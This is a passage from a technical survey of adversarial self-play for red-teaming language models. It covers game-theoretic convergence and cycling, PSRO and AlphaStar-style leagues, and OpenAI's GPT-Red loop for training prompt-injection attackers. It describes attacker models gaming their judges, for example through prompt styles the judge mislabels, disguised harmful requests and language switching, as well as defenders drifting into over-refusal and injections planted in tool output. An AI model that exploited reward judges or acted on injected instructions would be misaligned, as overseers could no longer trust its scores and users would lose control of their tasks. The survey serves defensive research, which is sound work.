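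Fixed rules can catch failures that a language model misses. During multi-turn training, AdvGRPO's attacker often began to answer the harmful request itself instead of persuading the defender to answer it. Bullwinkel and colleagues now set a prompt's score to zero if it shows signs of such an answer, such as numbered lists or blocks of code. Their ablations did not include this rule, so its effect on the defender is unknown. A filter's pass rate also means little unless the reader knows what the filter checks. After training, Tava's filter found at most 2.9% of the attacks in any test set invalid, but it can't detect drift.

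### Attacks that exploit the judge

A judge's average error rate does little to predict what will happen when an attacker trains against it. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies overall, but 20% of the safe replies to one unusual style of prompt. If real attacks succeed 5% of the time, the attacker gets more reward by switching to that style. Measured success then rises from about 6% to 20%, while real success falls to zero. In a system like Tava's, the defender would next learn to prefer refusals over those harmless replies, which would make it over-refuse.

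Self-RedTeam's judge also labels the attacker's prompts, which gives the attacker another way to exploit it. If the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels it harmless, a defender that correctly refuses it loses part of its reward. A defender could also fool a judge by switching languages, so AdvGRPO gives it no reward when more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English goal are non-Latin.

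One check is to evaluate the trained defender with a judge that wasn't used in training. Liu and colleagues did this using a different classifier and PAIR, a method that repeatedly refines its attacks. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.5% to 18.5% after self-play. They also trained a defender with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the original on eight of 11 safety measures. Both results suggest that the defenders really improved, but they don't show how many of the attacker's recorded successes during training were genuine.

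A pairwise judge, which made AdvGame's defender much safer, is another option, but an attacker could still learn whatever features the judge wrongly prefers.

Tan and colleagues instead train the judge alongside the other two models. The judge classifies each reply as unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the defender earns −1, 0 or 1 respectively. The judge learns from the latest exchanges, which several other models label by majority vote. Over training, its accuracy rose from 48% to 56% with 4 billion parameters, from 55% to 64% with 8 billion, and from 97% to 98% with 14 billion.

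The two smaller judges were still wrong on more than a third of the test replies, and the largest had little room to improve. The test set leaves out replies on which two labelling methods disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. Tan and colleagues did not compare their system with one that had a fixed judge, so the benefit of training the judge is unproven. They also warn that a closed loop could amplify the judge's errors from round to round.

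Updating the judge also makes success rates from different rounds incomparable, because a drop could mean that the defender is safer or that the judge counts fewer attacks as successful. To keep the judge current with new attacks, a developer can use the latest version for rewards and measure success rates with a frozen copy that has been checked against human labels.

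## Why adversarial training can converge or cycle

Even if every attack is valid, varied and correctly judged, repeated rounds may not make the defender safer overall. The defender can lose its resistance to old attacks while learning to stop new ones, and the attacker can then return to the old ones. Game theory helps explain when this happens. The papers on two co-training systems, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, also use it to argue where training should end up.

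### Three attacks and three defences

Suppose an attacker can use role-play, translation, or a request spread over several turns. The defender can guard well against only one of these at a time, and each guard leaves a different weakness. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| | Guard against role-play | Guard against translation | Guard against multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
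| Translation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Multi-turn | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the attacker's payoff is the success rate and the defender's is its negative, the game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. The defender's best response to role-play is to guard against it. The attacker's best response to that is translation, which works 90% of the time. The defender then guards against translation, the attacker moves to multi-turn requests, the defender guards against those, and role-play works again. As in rock, paper, scissors, each change is an improvement against the current opponent, but after six changes both players are back where they started.

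A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, but the players can randomise. If each picks among its three options with equal probability, neither can move the success rate from 50% by changing its own strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium when players can randomise.

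*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance from equilibrium by the exploitability gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium, and it can be large even when the attack success rate is low. When the attacker uses role-play and the defender guards against it, the success rate is only 10%, but the gap is 0.8 because the attacker could switch to translation.

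Whether an equilibrium exists, whether training reaches it, and whether the result is safe are separate questions that people often conflate. This game has an equilibrium, but players who keep switching to their best responses never reach it, and a defender that did reach it would still fail half the time.

### Gradient steps that circle the equilibrium

Neural networks learn by small steps, not by jumping to a best response, but small steps can cycle too. The simplest example is the game

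f(x, y) = xy

in which one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding the new values gives 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01. Over 100 steps, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 while the players circle the equilibrium about one and a half times. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it.

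If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new value of x, the drift stops and the distance always stays within about 5% of its starting value. In this game, alternating updates like those in AdvGRPO and MAGIC would prevent divergence but not cycles.

The average position is closer to equilibrium than the current one. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the 100 simultaneous steps end 1.64 from equilibrium, but the average of the positions along the way is only 0.26 from it. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a general version of this behaviour. Each player "follows the regularized leader", meaning it maximises its total past payoff minus a term that discourages extreme policies. In two-player zero-sum games, average play approaches equilibrium. But if the equilibrium gives every action some probability, as in the three-attack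 game, actual play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began, for almost every starting point and whatever regularising term each player uses. The proof assumes continuous time. With discrete steps, average play is guaranteed to approach equilibrium only if the steps shrink.

A guarantee about averages is hard to use with neural networks, because averaging their weights does not average their behaviour. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the moving averages of weights in AdvGame. A developer could instead keep many old defenders and choose one at random for each conversation, an approach related to fictitious play and other population methods. But an attacker who could keep starting new conversations would eventually reach the most vulnerable defender.

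### How a penalty stops the cycling

A penalty on each player can make the current policies converge as well. With a quadratic penalty of strength 0.2, the game becomes

f(x, y) = xy + (0.2/2)x² − (0.2/2)y²

and the updates become

x ← 0.98x − 0.1y

y ← 0.98y + 0.1x

The squared distance is now multiplied by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704 at each step, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.22 of its starting value. The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. With steps of 0.1, the players still spiral outwards if the penalty strength is below about 0.05.

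The KL penalty in language-model training pulls each model towards its reference model, much as the quadratic penalty pulls x and y towards zero. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) proved that adding a KL term to the rewards makes the current policies converge in two-player zero-sum games, including games with hidden information. This doesn't contradict Mertikopoulos and colleagues, because their players weigh a fixed regularising term against a total payoff that can keep growing, whereas the KL penalty is applied again with each reward.

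However, the penalised game generally has a different equilibrium. In the xy example, the penalties pull towards zero, which is also the original equilibrium. If the penalty on x pulled towards 1 instead, the players would settle at about x = 0.04 and y = 0.19, a distance of 0.20 from that equilibrium. Halving the strength of both penalties would halve the distance but slow convergence. The same trade-off appears in finite games. Fiegel and colleagues show that a KL-penalised game has a single equilibrium, and that its exploitability gap in the original game is at most proportional to the strength of the penalty.

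In red teaming, the usual reference is the model from before adversarial training, which is unlikely to be at equilibrium. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) measured the effect in Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, and several small matrix games with known equilibria. When the reference was fixed away from equilibrium, the players settled on policies with an exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25. When the reference started at an equilibrium and Leal regularly reset it to the current policy, the median exploitability was 0.00005. In games with many equilibria, the reference also largely determined which one the players reached.

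Perolat and colleagues proved that moving the reference works in general. If the penalised game is solved repeatedly, with each solution becoming the next reference, the solutions converge to the original equilibrium. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a second option, gradually weakening the penalty. Either could harm red teaming, because a fixed reference also keeps the attacker's prompts readable and varied.

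Even when the current policies converge, they may do so slowly. Fiegel and colleagues consider players who see only their own payoffs. After T rounds, the exploitability gap of the average policy can shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2), but no method can guarantee better than T^(−1/4) for the current policies. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds for the average policy and 100 million for the current policies. The exact rates don't carry over to red teaming, where the defender sees the attacker's prompt, but the reason for them is relevant: as one player approaches equilibrium, the other's options become almost equally good, so it gets little information about which is better.

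Against a defender that mixes the three guards equally, all three attacks succeed half the time. Nearly every group of 16 attempts would then contain both successes and failures, but the attacker could not learn which family of attacks to prefer, because any differences in reward between families would be due to chance.

### Transitive and cyclic parts

Most games combine a contest of strength with cycles like those in rock, paper, scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every symmetric zero-sum game, in which both players have the same role, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Self-play relies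 on the transitive part because it assumes that a player who beats its latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones.

Red teaming isn't symmetric, since attackers and defenders do different things, but we can treat the attacker and defender saved in one round as a team. Team A's score against team B is the success rate of A's attacker against B's defender, minus the success rate of B's attacker against A's defender. The two constructed cross-play tables in the section on measurement give the following scores.

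| Comparison | Steady progress | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2 against round 1 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Round 3 against round 2 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Round 3 against round 1 | +0.65 | −0.20 |

In both cases each team beats the one before it, so a developer who compared only successive rounds would see progress in both. But in the relapse example the team from round 1 beats the team from round 3, which completes a cycle. Rating each team by its average score separates the part of the results that ratings can explain from the cyclic part that they can't. Under steady progress, the ratings leave only 0.03 of each comparison unexplained. In the relapse example they leave 0.20 unexplained and differ from each other by at most 0.10, so most of the game is cyclic.

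Real games usually have both parts, and according to *A-PSRO* (2023), gradient-based learning often stalls in the cyclic part. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) counted cycles among programs that a language model wrote to fight one another in the game Core War. Evolving each program against up to ten past winners, instead of just the latest one, produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors triples. Finding no cycles among saved models is weaker evidence than finding some because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a strategy that looks inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

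*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the red-teaming version of this problem as forgetting by the defender. It measures how much the average success rate of attacks that worked in an earlier round has risen since that round. This measure can miss a relapse, because it compares the current defender with one that had not yet learned to resist those attacks. In the relapse example, the first attacker's success rate goes from 0.60 to 0.30 and then to 0.65. The final rate is only 0.05 higher than at the start, but 0.35 higher than against the second defender. The best defender so far would be a better baseline.

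### What Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues motivate self-play with a theorem about safety at equilibrium. In their idealised game, a reward model scores each reply between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. By the theorem, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium.

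Liu and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but it can also be proved directly. Let V be the average score at equilibrium. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything. It can't gain by switching to that strategy, so V is at least 0. The attacker could send any one prompt every time. It can't gain by switching either, so no prompt scores below V. Every prompt therefore scores at least 0.

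The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. When they do, the theorem bounds only the average score for each prompt. On a prompt the attacker never sends, the defender could give an excellent reply half the time and an unsafe one the other half, and still have an average score of zero.

Wen and colleagues close this loophole in MAGIC with a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. If a safe fallback is always available, none of the defender's replies can then score below zero. This guarantee depends only on the stronger assumption about the defender, but training tests the defender only on the prompts it receives.

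Real training will at best come close to an equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Because the defender could refuse everything, we know only that V ≥ −ε. Because the attacker could repeat any one prompt, the average score on each prompt is at least V − ε, and therefore at least −2ε. With ε = 0.05, that lower bound is −0.1. If all safe replies score 0, the defender gives an unsafe reply to any given prompt at most 10% of the time.

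That bound requires ε to cover every prompt the attacker could send, but training by gradient steps makes the attacker at most locally optimal. Suppose the attacker uses role-play and translation, which the defender always refuses, and almost never produces a multi-turn attack, which would always succeed. Small changes to its weights bring almost no gain, so training appears to have converged with an average score of 0. Yet switching to multi-turn attacks would lower the score to −1. The true ε is therefore 1, which gives a bound of −2 and guarantees nothing, because scores cannot fall below −1.

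Attackers can differ that much in practice. On GPT-6-Luna, only the trained attacker ever succeeded. A defender's near-perfect record against its own training partner is therefore weak evidence of how close the pair is to equilibrium.

Self-RedTeam's training game also differs from the one in the theorem. The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for correctly deciding whether to refuse. If the two rewards are equal, a harmful reply to a prompt that the judge considers harmless scores 0, the same as an unnecessary refusal, so a score of zero no longer implies safety. Training also adds rewards for format and faithfulness, which Liu and colleagues interpret as approximate limits on the allowed policies, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits. The proof also assumes that each player can change its policy independently, but one model playing both roles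 can't do this freely. Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

### AdvGame's argument for a unique equilibrium

AdvGame isn't zero-sum, so Paulus and colleagues can't rely on the minimax theorem. They argue instead that the KL penalties give the game exactly one equilibrium. The argument assumes tabular policies, in which the probability of each reply to a prompt can change without affecting replies to any other prompt, as in a lookup table.

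Under this assumption, the defender's task splits into a separate problem for each prompt. The attacker affects how often each problem arises but not its solution. The KL penalty makes each problem strongly concave, so it has a single best solution, given by the formula for KL-penalised training in the first section. Once the defender's table is fixed, the attacker's task likewise splits into one problem per seed, each with a single solution. The two tables form the unique equilibrium.

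A developer with such tables would have no reason to train in rounds, because the best defence doesn't depend on the attacker. The developer could find that defence first and then find the best attack against it. The three-attack game cycled because the defender had to choose one guard before seeing the attack, and each guard left it weaker against some other attack. A lookup table can learn to refuse one harmful prompt without changing its other responses, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training it on one attack can therefore change its replies to another, which is one way cycles can return.

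Training can also cycle because the defender has limited information. As Paulus and colleagues acknowledge, the solution in their derivation depends on the original seed and on whether it was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. When the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the attacker does better to use it for harmful seeds if the defender answers it, and for harmless seeds if the defender deflects it. The best defence then depends on the attacker, and the two can keep adapting to each other without settling, even with lookup tables.

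A unique equilibrium can still be unsafe. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 30% of the time and refuses otherwise, and that harmful replies earn a reward of 0 and refusals earn 1. The best penalised policy still gives the harmful reply about 5.5% of the time when β = 0.5, falling to about 0.002% when β = 0.1.

### Why the guarantees don't extend to neural networks

Both arguments concern policies, but training adjusts weights. A problem that has a single peak when each probability can change independently may have many peaks, or none that gradient steps can find, when the probabilities depend on shared weights. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied games in which players control their strategies indirectly through parameters, as in a neural network. They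 found that gradient steps could cycle or settle at points that do not solve the game, depending on the game. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, found that a broad class of training methods can be drawn towards sets that contain no stationary point, even in two-dimensional problems that closely resemble xy. A run that has stopped making progress may therefore be neither at a solution of the game nor at a stationary point.

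Convergence proofs exist, but under restrictive conditions. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) proves convergence when the underlying game is strictly convex for one player and strictly concave for the other. Without that property, adding a penalty restores convergence, but to the solution of a slightly different game, much as in the xy example.

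Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, give what they believe is the first convergence guarantee for games between two-layer neural networks. It requires random initial weights, alternating updates and a loss with a particular convex structure in the networks' outputs. The networks must also be very wide, and the required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the data requires networks eight times as wide. The guarantee doesn't cover language models, which have many more layers, start from pretrained weights, and learn from sampled text and a judge's imperfect scores.

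*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that the current policies in KL-penalised games converge when the players learn from a fixed set of recorded games, but leaves the alignment of language models to future work. Wen and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models and approximate it with alternating updates. Yu and colleagues build on the same game and report that in practice training falls into local optima, where the attacker relies on a few strategies and the defender forgets earlier attacks.

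A developer can test whether a defender is far from equilibrium by freezing it and training new attackers against it from several starting points. If a new attacker does better than the old one, the difference is a lower bound on the exploitability gap. If none does, the defender may be close to equilibrium, or all the attackers may have missed the same weakness.

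## Training against populations of attackers and defenders

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker gets no practice on earlier attacks, so it can lose its resistance to them without losing any reward. Training against a population of past or deliberately different attackers brings those earlier attacks back into training. Similarly, an attacker trained against a population of defenders has less incentive to rely on one defender's quirks, which the others may not share. The main design choices are which opponents to keep and how often to use each one.

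### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which the mathematician G. W. Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of all its opponent's past choices. Suppose that in the three-attack game the defender has used each guard 33 times and then uses the role-play guard once more. An attacker that looked only at this last choice would switch to translation and expect to succeed 90% of the time. An attacker that looked at the whole record would expect translation to succeed 50.4% of the time, multi-turn attacks 50.0% and role-play 49.6%, so it would gain almost nothing by reacting to the last choice.

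In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium under fictitious play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) built on this result in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II. Fictitious self-play, the version for neural networks, trains the newest model against opponents drawn at random from all saved models.

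The guarantee covers the mixture of saved models, but a developer usually releases only one defender. However, a single language model may be able to learn all three guards at once. If so, old attackers matter mainly because they keep all three kinds of attack in its training data.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised fictitious play into policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO keeps a set of trained models for each side and repeats four steps:

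1. Test every saved attacker against every saved defender and record the results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to give each saved model a probability, for example its share in an equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, and a new defender against attackers drawn the same way.
4. Add the new models to the population and go back to step 1.

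Suppose the population starts with two attackers and two defenders from the three-attack game, and nobody has yet found multi-turn attacks or the guard against them.

| | Guard against role-play | Guard against translation | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Translation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Defender's share | 1/3 | 2/3 | |

At this equilibrium, attacks succeed 37% of the time, and neither side can do better with the models it has. The new attacker now trains against the role-play guard in a third of its games and the translation guard in the rest. If it discovers multi-turn attacks, they succeed 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 77% of the time. The new defender finds nothing better than its existing guards, because a multi-turn guard would let through 77% of the current attacks. With the new attacker added, the table and its equilibrium become:

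| | Guard against role-play | Guard against translation | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Translation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Multi-turn | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| Defender's share | 2/3 | 1/3 | |

Attacks now succeed 63% of the time. In the next iteration, the defender can learn the multi-turn guard, which would let through only 23% of the current mixture of attacks. The table then includes every option in the game. At equilibrium, each side uses each of its options a third of the time, and every attack succeeds 50% of the time.

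The first equilibrium looked stable at 37% only because multi-turn attacks were missing from the table. PSRO estimates safety against the attacks its training can find. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), the equilibrium of the saved models approaches that of the full game as long as each side keeps adding new policies. But *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that the reinforcement learning in step 3 may not find a good response, especially in complex tasks. Lanctot and colleagues also point out that in rock, paper, scissors, as here, the method has to find every option before it reaches the equilibrium.

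The example also shows how equilibrium weights can cause forgetting. Role-play gets no weight in the second table because multi-turn attacks do better against both guards. The next guard therefore never trains on role-play and lets through 90% of role-play attacks. To limit this, Lanctot and colleagues give every saved model a minimum probability. If 30% of the batch were reserved for these minimums and split evenly among three attackers, role-play would keep at least 10% of the batch.

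Simpler methods are special cases of PSRO that weight opponents differently. Fictitious play weights all saved opponents equally, and iterated best response puts all the weight on the latest saved one. Independent reinforcement learning puts all the weight on the opponent currently in training, as do most of the co-training systems described so far.

### AlphaStar's league

Weighting all opponents equally wastes training effort, because a strong player already beats many of its old opponents almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues used two rules that weight each opponent according to x, the learner's current win rate against it. One rule makes the weight proportional to (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p grows. The other makes it proportional to x(1 − x), the same formula as the learnability score for goals, which favours opponents near the learner's own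 level.

The table applies these rules to a defender facing four saved attackers, with x as the share of attacks it resists.

| Attacks resisted | Equal weights | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 60% | 25% | 20% | 48% |
| 20% | 25% | 79% | 32% |

AlphaStar's training population, called the league, had three kinds of agent. The main agents, the ones DeepMind wanted to use, played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all saved players, weighted towards the hardest. The remaining 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses.

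Main exploiters played against the current main agents. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against them, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from a model that imitated human players. If an exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it played half of them against earlier main agents near its own level, so that it had something to learn from. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league, and had a 25% chance of restarting each time they added a frozen copy to the league.

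In a smaller experiment with only main agents, Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents. Elo is a rating of playing strength, measured here against a separate set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
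| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced a strong but forgetful agent. Training equally against all past versions reduced the forgetting but produced a much weaker agent, which would be expected to lose about 90% of games against the self-play agent, based on their ratings. The half-and-half mixture was both strong and less forgetful. Adding main exploiters then raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the extra agent types greatly increase the computation required.

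In red teaming, a main exploiter would be an attacker trained from a fresh start against only the current defender, and a league exploiter would look for attacks that work on every saved defender. Restarting is harder in red teaming because a fresh attacker may never succeed against a hardened model. One answer, based on AlphaStar's 20% rule, is to let the new attacker practise on earlier defenders until it can compete with the current one.

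Small leagues can also fail to produce variety. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent copied AlphaStar's league with about a thirtieth of its training throughput. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early-game strategies, and the rest of the league was limited in variety and strength. To counter this, they started exploiters from different models, each fine-tuned on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and kept training old exploiters that could still find weaknesses. A red-teaming developer could likewise start each attacker from a model fine-tuned on examples of a different class of attack.

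### An early version with language models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied PSRO to chatbots with 3 billion parameters. Each conversation had three exchanges. The first attack came from a human-written dataset, and the attacker wrote the other two. A reward model scored how toxic each reply was. The attacker earned that score plus a bonus for diversity, and the defender earned the negative of the attacker's reward.

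Both sides improved over 15 iterations, and the estimated exploitability gap fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity scale. The final attacker succeeded against the untrained defender about 70% of the time, up from 40% for the untrained attacker, while the final defender resisted the untrained attacker almost completely. When the final attackers faced the final defenders, about 10% of attacks succeeded.

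Ma and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender separately, each against one fixed opponent. In the table, a positive toxicity score means the attacker won.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a fixed defender | That fixed defender | +10.02 |
| Trained on a fixed defender | Trained in the population | −6.90 |
| Fixed attacker | Trained on that fixed attacker | −9.65 |
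| Trained in the population | Trained on a fixed attacker | +7.43 |

Models trained against one fixed opponent beat that opponent easily but lost to models from the population. This shows the weakness of training against a fixed opponent, but it doesn't show that training against old opponents was necessary, because the comparison didn't include a run in which each side trained only against the other's latest model.

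Ma and colleagues offer another argument for populations. They found that the variance of the payoffs rose and then fell during training, and they take this as support for the "spinning top" hypothesis that games are most cyclic at intermediate skill. But variance could also rise because one side temporarily pulled ahead. Counting cycles in the cross-play table would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

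### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI used a population on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and its opponents included GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models. The attacker and defenders trained simultaneously. The run took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would keep its general abilities.

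Each pass through the training loop has seven steps:

1. The training program draws a task, consisting of a conversation and a set of files, and picks a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will appear, usually in the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal and some information about the task.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
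4. The program checks that the attack is valid, and gives the attacker a reward of 0 if it isn't.
5. The program inserts a valid attack at the chosen point, and the defender continues the task from there.
6. The program scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal and the defender on whether it completed the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The checks in step 4 limit GPT-Red to changes a realistic attacker could make. It may edit one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require the attack to match the tool's data format. For jailbreaks, the checks reject conversations that no plausible user would have, and prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate or reword it.

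OpenAI inspected examples and judged its checks highly effective, but gives no error rate. It also says its attackers often exploited ambiguities in a task's instructions or reward function, so some recorded successes in those tasks may reflect flaws in the task instead of weaknesses in the defender.

The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric. A defender that ignores an injected instruction but also abandons the user's task has not succeeded, even though the attacker has failed. This removes the incentive to resist attacks by doing nothing. It also means the game isn't zero-sum, so the convergence guarantees for fictitious play and PSRO don't apply. The rewards are symmetric in many of the direct prompt-injection tasks, where the attacker writes a message that conflicts with higher-priority instructions.

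### What the pool of defenders adds

In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each model's particular weaknesses. To test this, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight, where they did not always work.

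OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks, but selection could produce the same pattern without any tailoring. If the attacker writes general-purpose drafts that each have a 30% chance of working on any given defender, tests them on one defender, and submits those that work, its submissions will succeed more often on that defender than on the other eight. A better test would compare the attacker's first drafts for different defenders, before it had seen any replies.

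Other experiments support training both sides together. On a task about conflicting instructions, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all saved defenders, including old ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to repeat one kind of attack.

OpenAI also compared three kinds of attacker for training the defender: a frozen prompted model, the same model with the ability to test its drafts, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender's resistance to direct prompt injections from held-out tests rose fastest and ended highest with the co-trained attacker, with almost no reversals along the way. These controlled runs used a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. They show the benefit of an attacker that keeps learning, but they don't compare one defender with many.

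### Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks

After GPT-Red's training had ended, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections and added them to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 had not been one of the defenders that trained alongside GPT-Red, so this last stage resembles the older kind of round, in which a finished attacker supplies data for a new defender. Keeping the two models separate also let OpenAI keep GPT-Red's attacking skills out of the model it released. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way, starting with GPT-5.2 according to its paper, or GPT-5.3 according to its announcement.

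OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks harder than those it had trained on. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by their average success against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web browsing, and held out agentic coding entirely. During training, GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% on these held-out tests and reached 89% on the one where it did best.

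This split is a harder test than a random one, since the defender has to generalise from weak attacks to strong ones. But both halves came from the same attacker, so they may share patterns particular to it. The split also keeps the strongest attacks out of training, so a developer who uses it gives up some adversarial pressure to get a better measurement.

OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack each recent model in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, using scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red's average success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. In the same setting, it had broken 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red teamers broke 13%. The 84% and 4% figures can't be compared directly to measure the improvement, because the first is the share of scenarios broken and the second is an average over attempts.

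The results also depend on which attacks are included. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust version, fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But GPT-5.6 failed against about 4% of attacks from a separate run that had specialised in imitating the defender's reasoning, compared with about 95% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in over-refusal.

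GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the contest, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. Most of the other evidence comes from OpenAI's own attackers. OpenAI did not publish results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the comparison with earlier models can't separate the effect of those attacks from other changes between versions. GPT-Red trained mostly on text-based prompt injections, and less on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

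Yin, Jin and colleagues' attacker reached 45% against GPT-5.6-Terra, a less robust version, but that figure allows ten attempts per case, so it conflicts with the figures above less than it seems to. Even with a 4% chance of success per attempt, an attacker would break about a third of cases within ten independent attempts.

### A controlled test of old opponents

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *CoER* whether training against past opponents helps. They trained a defender based on Qwen3.5-9B to use tools while an attacker inserted instructions into the tools' output. The attacker could inject text several times during one task and adapt to what the defender had done. Each side trained against a mixture of the other's current model and frozen earlier versions.

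When neither side trained against past opponents, the defender completed 51.7% of tasks safely under adaptive attack. This rose to 52.2% or 52.7% when only one side did, depending on the side, and to 54.1% when both did. All three versions that used past opponents played the same total share of games against them. Past opponents also strengthened the attacker, which succeeded against the original defender 65.7% of the time when both sides used them, compared with 58.2% and 63.1% when only one did.

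The defender's gain is small, and each version comes from a single training run. Repeating the evaluation three times gave a gap of 1.9 points between training without past opponents and training with them on both sides, but repeated evaluations don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

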